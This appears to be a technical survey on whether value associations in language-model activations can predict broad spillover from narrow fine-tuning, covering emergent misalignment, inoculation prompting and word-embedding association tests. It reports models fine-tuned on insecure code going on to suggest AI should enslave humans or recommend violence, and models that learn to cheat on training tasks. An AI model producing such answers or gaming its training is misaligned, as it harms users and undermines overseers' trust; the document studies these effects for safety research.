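# Measuring value associations in language model representations to predict the broad effects of narrow training

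## Narrow training, broad values and directions in a model

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. Developers often train a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, and this sometimes changes the model's behaviour far outside the subject of the data. In the best-known case, a model trained to write code with security holes also began to suggest that AI should enslave humans. A spillover is a change in behaviour or values outside the domain of the training data.

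One explanation is that the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, already associate features of the task with moral attitudes or kinds of character. Training that changes one would then also change the other. If researchers could measure these associations before training, they might be able to predict which datasets will have broad effects.

### Fine-tuning

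A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining first sets the weights by teaching the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable given the prompt. It does this by lowering the loss −Σ log p(answer token | prompt and earlier answer tokens). This sum often excludes the prompt's own tokens. For example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compute the loss only on the assistant's turns. The prompt still affects what the model learns, because the model learns to give the answer in that context.

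Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If p is the model in training and p₀ the frozen copy, the loss is −log σ(β[log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β controls how far the model may move from p₀. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that DPO does not need a reward model but still needs a dataset of preferences.

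Either method can update every weight, or only a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix W. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank of 32 for some of its runs. At that rank, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The correction starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) relies on this property when it gives each persona its own adapter. Because the adapter holds the entire difference between the model before and after training, it is convenient for comparing the two.

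### Activations, directions and cosine similarity

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given piece of text. Researchers usually take it at the last token of a prompt or average it over the tokens of an answer.

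*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the residual stream as a space organised around directions, each corresponding to some feature of the text. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives a number that reflects how strongly the feature applies at that point. The simplest way to find a direction is to collect activations for two contrasting sets of texts, average each set and subtract one average from the other. Doing this with harmful and harmless answers gives a candidate harm direction.

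A value direction is a direction that tracks a moral property or a value, such as harm or honesty. If an honesty direction works, honest texts not used to construct it fall further along it than dishonest ones. The researcher who chose the texts also names the direction, which may track more than its name suggests. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that representations of moral, grammatical and economic value were correlated in many of the models it examined. In such a model, a direction labelled "morally good" might partly track whether a sentence is grammatical.

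Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). In a hypothetical model whose activations have only two numbers, subtracting the average activation for secure code from the average for insecure code might give (3, 4), and subtracting the average for kind advice from the average for malicious advice might give (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Moving the activations five units along the insecure-code direction would therefore move them 4.8 units along the malicious-advice direction. If the second vector were (−4, 3), the cosine would be 0, and the same move would not change the activations' position along the malicious-advice direction.

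In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of around 0.016 in size, so even 0.2 can be far from chance. But real activations are not randomly scattered. Texts that share a language, format or length have much in common whatever their moral content, so a fair baseline has to hold those features fixed.

Fine-tuning can work like steering, the technique of adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Beckmann and Butlin note that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream every time the model runs. If that vector lies along a value direction, the fine-tuning amounts to steering.

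### What counts as a value or a persona

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach in defining a value as a standard that guides action. Rokeach thought that values show most clearly when they are challenged, and the paper bases its test on this idea. It describes a scenario in which an agent must take exactly one of two actions, and it treats a value as a function that selects the action. When two values select different actions, the model's choice indicates which value it prioritizes.

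This is one working definition among several, and many researchers offer none. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values. The 79% figure is rough because the annotators agreed on whether a paper defines value 75% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22).

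"Persona" also has no settled definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, acknowledge that the field lacks a precise one. They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition, such as impoliteness, and specify it with a written description and a rubric for scoring answers. Beckmann and Butlin use a stricter definition, a stable profile that one can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the source of the text, as whatever persists across one speaker's documents. The speaker may write formally at work and casually to friends but must keep the same values.

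In practice, the definition depends largely on the scoring procedure, and the scorer is usually another language model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings of how evil 200 answers were with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.60. That is good enough for comparing averages over many answers but rather weak for judging any single answer.

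### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the central phenomenon by accident in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Betley was fine-tuning a model on insecure code for an unrelated experiment, happened to ask it about its own alignment, and got the answer that it was misaligned.

The training data consisted of 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security vulnerability that the user did not ask for, without warning them about it. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards.

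The team looked for effects elsewhere by asking the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, reproduce the eight main questions. Five are about what the model would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, what it really thinks about women and men, and what philosophical thoughts it has about humans and AIs. The other three come from users: one is bored, one wants to make money quickly, and one has had enough of her husband. In the follow-up experiments, judge models score each answer for alignment and coherence, and the researchers discard incoherent answers so that they don't mistake incoherence for malice.

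The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended violence, while the original model gave none. The same effect appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When the team reworded the questions to resemble a coding task, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%, as Dubiński and colleagues recount. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which narrowly harmful training data makes a model broadly harmful. Anna Soligo and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

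The main dataset had two controls. The "secure" set kept the users' requests but replaced the answers with secure code. The "educational" set kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as examples for a computer security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The educational control matters more than the secure one for any theory of spillover. The insecure and educational data both train the model to produce the same flawed code, so if the code alone determined the outcome, the two models should have turned out alike. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request in the educational data gives an innocent explanation for the flaw, whereas in the insecure data such an answer most likely comes from someone with bad intentions.

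*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the effect depends on the meaning of the text added to the prompt, not just its presence. Tan and colleagues placed an instruction before each insecure-code example during training and removed it for the test. An instruction stating that the model's code often has a subtle error greatly reduced broad misalignment, but a very similar instruction that mentioned writing code and no error did not. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the reduction. Tan and colleagues observed similar patterns in models trained on the educational data.

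The training answers do not have to be harmful. Tan and colleagues trained a model on eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this also produced some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. A filter for harmful content would not have flagged the dataset of eccentric tastes.

Later work qualifies the educational result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. At least for GPT-4.1, the innocent request in the training data seems to have confined misalignment to prompts that resemble that data, without preventing it.

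*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is brittle and suggests that some of it may reflect surface properties of the data, such as response length. The educational control partly avoids this problem because it reuses the insecure answers, so response length is the same. However, its prompts differ in wording as well as in implied intent.

### Three claims about association

An association is a measured tie between two things in a model's representations, such as a task feature and a value direction. The hypothesis is that such associations exist before fine-tuning and that narrow training changes broader values through them. In a study of models that learn to cheat on their training tasks, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues proposed that pretraining creates an association between cheating and misalignment, and that a suitable instruction during training interrupts it. Dubiński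 and colleagues add that the stronger the association, the less well such instructions should work. They point out that their own results fall in a plausible order, with a Hitler persona the hardest to suppress, insecure code next and obviously false trivia answers last. But they ranked the associations by judgement and compared rates from different tests. Neither group measured an association. Measuring one would mean separating three claims, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before.

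The *presence claim* is that the association exists in the model's representations before fine-tuning. For insecure code, it would mean that the difference between flawed and sound code points in partly the same direction as the difference between malicious and decent conduct, and that this overlap is larger than for comparable pairs of topics. Cosine similarities, association tests and probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) can all provide evidence for or against this claim. However, a positive result is fairly easy to get, because pretraining text is full of correlations and a model's activations may record many that have no effect on what it writes.

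The *use claim* is that the model's behaviour depends on the association. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a version of this requirement from philosophy, Harding's "use criterion", under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in the pattern to perform its task. Researchers test this by adding a direction, or removing it (ablation), and observing whether the behaviour changes. If adding a malice direction produces malicious text, the model uses that direction, but insecure code may still have no connection with it. To support the use claim, changing the code feature must alter behaviour outside coding, and must do so through the value direction. Work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, mostly tests the simpler question of whether changing a trait direction changes the behaviour associated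 with that trait.

The *prediction claim* is that the association, measured before training, forecasts the spillover. Developers would care about this claim, but successful forecasting does not by itself confirm the other two. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Closer prompts got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best-performing layer and averages prompts in groups of up to 20. The measure contains no value direction, and Li and colleagues reject both the idea of one general misalignment direction and the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. An association between task and value would therefore have to predict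 something that similarity between prompts does not.

Predicting which questions a model will answer badly after training on a given dataset is a different problem from choosing between datasets. The results of Li and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues concern the first problem. Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to explain between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores across test questions. The insecure and educational datasets are a hard test case for the second problem. A method that examines only the answers in them must give both the same forecast, which will be wrong for one of them on the standard questions.

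## Association tests on word and sentence vectors

Years before anyone fine-tuned a chat model on insecure code, researchers measured associations in vectors, mostly to find human prejudices that language models had picked up from text. For example, they tested whether women's names lay closer to words about family than men's names did. The same tests can provide evidence for or against the presence claim if code samples replace the names and words about character replace the family words, but the objections to the tests still apply.

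### From reaction times to word vectors

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures people's associations between concepts by how fast they sort words. In one version, participants group flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, then do the reverse. Most are much quicker at the first task, and psychologists take the difference as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects.

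*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity between word embeddings in place of reaction time. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), with two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). An early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), explains that the test uses sets because most words have several meanings, which makes a comparison of two single words noisy.

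Each target word w first gets a score, which is positive if the word is closer to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds up these scores for each target set and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size d expresses the gap between the two sets relative to the spread of the scores:

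d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A permutation test then gives a p-value. The researcher pools the target words, divides them in half in every possible way, and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce an S at least as large as the original. If flowers and insects did not differ in pleasantness, we would not expect the original division to produce an unusually large S.

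Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a set of 300-number word vectors that its developers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. All ten of their tests came out in the expected direction. Some of the results were:

| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
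| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns are not on the same scale, because the IAT's effect size and p-value come from a sample of people, while WEAT treats words as its subjects. A small p-value in WEAT therefore means that the pattern is consistent across the listed words.

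An association in the vectors can also reflect a fact about the world. With a related test, Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how closely each was associated with female terms. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Similarly, a model might associate insecure code with malice because attackers exploit it, without representing its author as malicious.

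### A worked example with code

Suppose a researcher uses a model's activations for two insecure and two secure pieces of code to score how much more closely each piece is associated with "malicious" than with "benevolent". The insecure pieces score 0.30 and 0.20, and the secure pieces score 0.05 and −0.05. The means are 0.25 and 0, and the sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.155. The effect size is the difference between the means divided by this standard deviation, or about 1.6. By the usual conventions, an effect size above 0.8 is large.

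The p-value is much less impressive. The test statistic is (0.30 + 0.20) − (0.05 − 0.05) = 0.50. Of the six ways to divide four items into two labelled pairs, only the real division gives a value that high, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. No scores could produce a lower p-value with two items per set. The minimum is 1/20 with three items per set, 1/70 with four, and 1/12,870 with eight.

Some implementations would give a different p-value for the same four numbers. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that Caliskan and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the recalculated statistics and read the p-value from its tail, rather than counting the divisions directly. In this example, that method would give about 0.05.

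The effect size also cannot exceed 2, or 1.73 with four items and a sample standard deviation, so 1.6 is close to the maximum. It does not depend on the absolute size of the scores. Dividing all four by 100 would leave d unchanged, even though the insecure items would then be only 0.0025 closer to "malicious" on average. Absolute size matters for spillover because, if fine-tuning moves activations along an insecure-code direction, the resulting movement along a malice direction depends on the cosine between the two. A study of fine-tuning would therefore need to report the raw differences as well as d.

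The choice of attribute words can also confound the test. "Malicious" is common in writing about computer security, where it describes inputs, software and attackers, so insecure code could score high on it simply because both belong to that subject. Words such as "cruel" and "kind" would better test moral character, and secure code that handles passwords or blocks attacks would be a better comparison than code on unrelated subjects.

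Finally, the items would have to include the users' requests, since only the requests differ between the insecure and educational datasets. Scoring the whole exchange requires vectors for longer passages.

### Sentences and contexts

The original WEAT uses one vector per word, but in a language model, the activation for a word depends on the text before it, and in some models also on the text after it. From 2019 to 2021, researchers proposed several ways to adapt the test.

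May and colleagues' Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates, such as "This is Katie" or "Katie is here", and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. Of the seven models they tested, several of the older ones reproduced the human biases, but BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, showed little sign of them. May and colleagues warned against concluding that BERT was unbiased, because the test can detect bias but can't show that a model has none. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) extended the approach to the vector of the word itself within the sentence, using 92 tests.

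Templates multiply the number of items without adding much independent evidence. If the researcher in the worked example put each piece of code into ten templates, each set would have 20 items, and there would be about 138 billion ways to divide the 40 items into two equal sets. The p-value could be tiny, but the evidence would still come from only two pieces of insecure code and two pieces of secure code. Keeping all the copies of an item together during the permutation would restore the minimum p-value of 1/6. This problem may help explain why May and colleagues found significant associations more often with sentences than with single words, even though single words tended to give larger effects.

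The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in 2021, uses natural sentences instead. It collects many sentences containing each word, usually from Reddit comments, and calculates the model's vector for the word in each one. It then repeatedly picks one vector per word and computes a WEAT effect size, ESᵢ. The default, according to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), is 10,000 repetitions. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

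CES = Σ vᵢ ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) defines the weight vᵢ as the inverse of the sum of the variance within sample i and the variance between samples, so noisier samples count for less. *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) applied the method to ten AI-generated lesson scripts for training tutors.

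So many repetitions make almost any result statistically significant. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) ran CEAT on five models, and the only non-significant results were for gender in BLOOM. Even an effect size of 0.02 in BERT was significant. In the worked example, by contrast, a near-maximal effect could not reach significance.

To apply CEAT's basic idea to the insecure-code question, a researcher could place the same flawed code after many different requests, such as a bug fix, a homework question or a computer security class, and measure how its association with malice varies. If the association weakened when the user had asked for vulnerable code, this would fit the result of the educational control. If it stayed the same, an association between the code and malice could not explain why the two datasets had different effects.

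A third method uses the probabilities that BERT assigns to missing words instead of comparing vectors. It is the log-probability bias score of Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), from *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. To measure how strongly BERT associates "programmer" with men, they obtain the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer", then hide "programmer" as well and obtain the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___". The association is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, which corrects for "he" being a likely word in general. The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she".

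For instance, suppose "he" and "she" each have a probability of 0.2 in the sentence with two blanks. If mentioning programmers raises "he" to 0.4 and lowers "she" to 0.1, the associations are log 2 and log ½, or about 0.69 and −0.69, and the bias score is about 1.39.

Using a score based on BERT's probabilities, Kurita and colleagues found significant biases in all five categories they tested, whereas WEAT on the same model found none at their threshold of 0.01. For associations between race and pleasantness, WEAT gave a larger effect size than the new score (1.00 against 0.89), but only the new score's result was significant. The two tests also used different target words, because Kurita and colleagues replaced many of the original names with common words such as "he" and "she" to keep the sentences grammatical. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from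 using probabilities.

Husse and Spitz's method relies on a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They note that adapting it to models that predict the next word, such as chat models, is not straightforward.

### Moral versions

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) at the Technical University of Darmstadt adapted these tests from social stereotypes to questions of right and wrong. They compared questions about actions with opposing answers. A follow-up article with the same title gives the moral score as cos(a, q) − cos(b, q), where q is the vector of a question such as "Should I murder people?" and a and b are the vectors of a positive and a negative answer. This is the WEAT word score with one sentence in each attribute set.

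An action's overall score is the average over many question-and-answer templates. According to TU Darmstadt's project page, *The Moral Choice Machine*, the method distinguished killing living beings from killing time, and eating from eating dirt. It therefore captured some effects of context that a score for the verb alone would miss.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the answers with a single moral direction. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions, computed sentence vectors with a version of BERT, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors varied most. They took this as the moral direction and scored each new phrase by its projection onto it.

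The scores agreed fairly well with human judgement. Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students and 234 people online yes-or-no questions about whether one should do various things. The correlations with the model's scores were 0.78 and 0.79. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4. There were also clear errors. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans" at −0.7, while the online participants rated it 0.8. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, against human ratings of 0.8 and 0.9.

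Some of the verbs used to find the direction, such as "steal" and "help", also appeared in the questions used to test it, which may have raised the correlations. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test on 966 pairs of statements that differed in a few words or a justification. The direction identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of the pairs, without any training on that dataset.

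The model's vectors contain moral information, but Schramowski and colleagues' choice of verbs made it the most prominent difference between actions. Principal component analysis does not use moral labels, but they had selected positive, neutral and negative verbs on the basis of earlier moral scores, so the result does not show that the model itself organises actions mainly by morality. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation among these verbs. When they chose verbs at random, it accounted for about 15% and had either no correlation with human judgements or only a moderate one.

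They also used the direction to reduce toxic text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At each step, the system scored the possible continuations and removed those below a threshold. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic result in ten attempts fell from 71% to 31%. The score is useful, but this result is not evidence for the use claim, because the direction came from BERT and filtered GPT-2's output from outside. The experiment did not test whether either model relies on such a direction when it writes.

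The group tested this direction on phrases that describe actions, which people can judge directly. Insecure code is very different from those phrases, because a function that fails to check its input does not describe an action, and the moral question is why somebody wrote it. A researcher could score a description such as "giving someone unsafe code without telling them", but that would not show that the model computes anything similar when it reads the code.

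### How much the set-up affects the score

May and colleagues doubted their own test because its results varied in ways they could not justify. For example, it gave very different p-values for associating men with mathematics rather than the arts and for associating men with science rather than the arts, though the two might be expected to be similar. In BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. In the first GPT model, the pattern was reversed, with 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.

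The choice of sentence template also had a large effect on the results. One test measured whether BERT associates competence more with men's names than with women's. The effect size was −0.81 for single words, 0.39 in bland sentences and 1.17 in sentences about engineers. The first result suggests that BERT favours women, and the last suggests that it favours men. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports erratic SEAT results for BERT when the templates include more context.

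Choosing suitable words is even harder in other languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that most of the nouns for both science and art in an existing Spanish version of WEAT were grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, whatever people think about women and science, so the team had to rebuild the lists using adjectives with both masculine and feminine forms. Secure and insecure code would likewise need to match on features such as programming language and libraries.

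Other criticisms are more theoretical. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit attitudes, although its name and word lists come from a test of implicit attitudes.

Husse and Spitz carried out the most systematic comparison of the adapted tests, with eight sets of words and up to five models. They ran two versions of SEAT that differ only in whether they use the sentence's vector or the word's. The correlation between the two versions' results was 0.84 in ELMo, an early contextual model, but −0.44 in BERT. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight tests per model, but a researcher would hope for strong agreement between two such similar methods.

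Small changes to the word lists also affected the results. On GPT-2, two CEAT results changed sign in the replication, one of them from −0.19 to 0.48. Husse and Spitz attribute this to keeping compound words whole where the original study had shortened them. For the log-probability score on flowers and insects, the full word lists gave 0.09, lists limited to words in BERT's vocabulary gave 0.17, and the original study's simplified lists gave 0.41. That study had reported 0.87.

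Some of the disagreement came from an error in the original SEAT code, which retrieved the wrong vectors from ELMo. A later study had reused the code. After Husse and Spitz corrected the error, ELMo's association of men's names with careers changed from −0.38 to 1.38, in line with most older models. They concluded that such errors had left the field in a worse state than people had thought, but that the methods agreed better once the errors were fixed. The correction does not explain the odd results that May and colleagues obtained for BERT and GPT.

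Cosine similarity may account for some of the remaining problems. May and colleagues suggested that it is a poor measure of similarity for sentence vectors. In contextual models, a few dimensions often have very large values for almost every text, and these can dominate the cosine. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, the first large and unrelated to morality and the second tracking malice. If "malicious" is (10, 1) and "benevolent" is (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98, although their malice values are opposite. Suppose also that a text's score is its cosine with "malicious" minus its cosine with "benevolent". A piece of code at (10, 1) then scores 0.020, and another at (20, 1) scores 0.010. Both have the same malice value, but the second scores half as much because its value on the unrelated dimension is twice as large.

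Subtracting the average activation removes the constant part of such a dimension, but not its variation between texts. Trained probes avoid the problem by learning from labelled examples which dimensions to use. However, Husse and Spitz found the cosine methods more stable than the log-probability score, which was undefined for some rare words. They tested only one probability method, so this finding may not apply to others.

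### Whether associations predict behaviour

An association test could be consistent and still be a poor predictor of what a model does. Researchers call measures of the vectors "intrinsic" and measures of performance on a task "extrinsic" or "downstream". Many bias researchers had assumed that the two kinds of measure are correlated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of models.

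They started with two common types of word embedding, word2vec and fastText, and increased or reduced their bias. They did this either by removing selected sentences from the text used to compute the vectors or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured WEAT, trained a system for a practical task on the vectors, and compared its performance for different groups. This comes closer to testing the use claim than a survey of models would, because it alters the associations and checks whether behaviour changes with them.

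The first task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system might fail to connect "she" with "the farmer". WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the system's bias when used with word2vec, but no significant correlation when used with fastText. The second task was detecting hate speech. In English, there was no overall relationship between WEAT and the system's bias. For one measure of bias, the correlation was positive when the team had moved the vectors and negative when they had removed sentences. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias about gender or migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to measure bias in applications directly, but accepted WEAT as a way to describe human texts.

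The main reply to the original result is that WEAT and the downstream tests measured different biases. WEAT's standard lists concern careers, science, art and family, and abusive tweets need not involve any of these. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed low or absent for hate speech. Even for coreference, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The mismatch of word lists therefore explains only part of the original result.

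*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) provides evidence that close matching may be necessary. An earlier study had found a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure of gender bias and several downstream ones, using the same dataset for both. *Choose Your Lenses* calculated the intrinsic measure on a different dataset about gender, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). This is discouraging for predicting spillover, which by definition appears outside the domain of the training data. A partial remedy would be to match at least one side of the measurement to the test. The target items would come from the fine-tuning data and the attribute items from the behaviour of interest, for example malicious and harmless answers to the questions about ruling the world or being bored.

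Results for contextual models are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models on the BiasInBios dataset and found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with their downstream bias, while another common measure correlated less well. Five models are too few to generalize from. Kurita and colleagues compared their score with BERT's errors on pronouns. BERT-based predictions were somewhat more likely to leave "she" unlinked to either person in a text when the topic had a male association. The rank correlation was 0.207, which is statistically significant in their large sample but of little use for predicting individual errors.

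There is better evidence that word vectors reflect human attitudes. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used vectors derived from language to predict people's attitudes towards thousands of common concepts. This supports using the tests to study the people who wrote the text, but a model that has learned about those attitudes does not necessarily act on them.

The most recent study, Abdullah X (2026), *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this distinction on eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. It used Chilean surnames, some associated with the upper class. Each model divided 100 probability points between levels of social status for a given surname. The models also assessed applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the name.

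All eight models gave upper-class surnames more high-status points than rare surnames, so the effect was not just a response to unusual names. The gap between upper-class and common surnames ranged from 6 points in GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models' decisions, however, barely changed with the surname. In five models, including Gemini, the difference in decisions between upper-class and common surnames fell within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations that Abdullah X had set in advance. The other three results were less certain, but none showed a consistent advantage for upper-class names.

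Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. Little follows from this number alone, because with eight models a standard 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, and a strong correlation would be hard to find when almost all the effects on decisions are close to zero. The result for Gemini is more informative, because it had a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions. Abdullah X obtained the associations by prompting, so the study does not show whether a measure of the models' activations would have predicted the effects better.

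The study also tested the models without any further training. An association that does not affect a model's decisions might still affect how the model generalises from new data. For example, fine-tuning Gemini to favour applicants from prestigious schools might also lead it to favour upper-class surnames, and the association might predict this change even though it did not predict the original decisions. Testing this would require measuring the association, fine-tuning the model on schools alone, and then repeating the decisions about surnames.

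## Probes for moral content

Researchers train a probe on a model's activations to detect a property of a text, such as whether it describes cruelty, without changing the model's weights. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, which researchers can compare with directions for other properties. Two studies from 2026 examined how models represent different moral concerns, one using directions from probes and the other using directions from averages. If these directions are sound, researchers could use them to represent values when comparing values with task features.

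### How a classifier becomes a direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. The total, w·h + b, is the text's score. In logistic regression, the most common method, the probe converts the score into a probability p = σ(w·h + b), and training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for texts that have the property and 0 for the others.

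The activations with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two groups, and w is perpendicular to it. Moving an activation along w changes the score as fast as possible, while moving it parallel to the boundary leaves the score unchanged. Researchers usually divide w by its length to keep only the direction. The length means little when a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that the weights then grow without limit unless training penalises large values, but their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

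Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a direction without any training. This difference of means can disagree with a trained probe even when the data contain no confound, for a reason Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that malice moves activations along (1, 0), that formality moves them along (0.6, 0.8), and that formality varies equally among malicious and benign texts. Formality cancels out of the averages, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). But a probe has to separate individual texts, and variation in formality makes the two groups overlap along that direction. If formality varies enough, the widest gap between the groups lies along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to formality. The cosine between the two methods' directions is then 0.8. If formality had moved activations along (0, 1) instead, the methods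 would have agreed.

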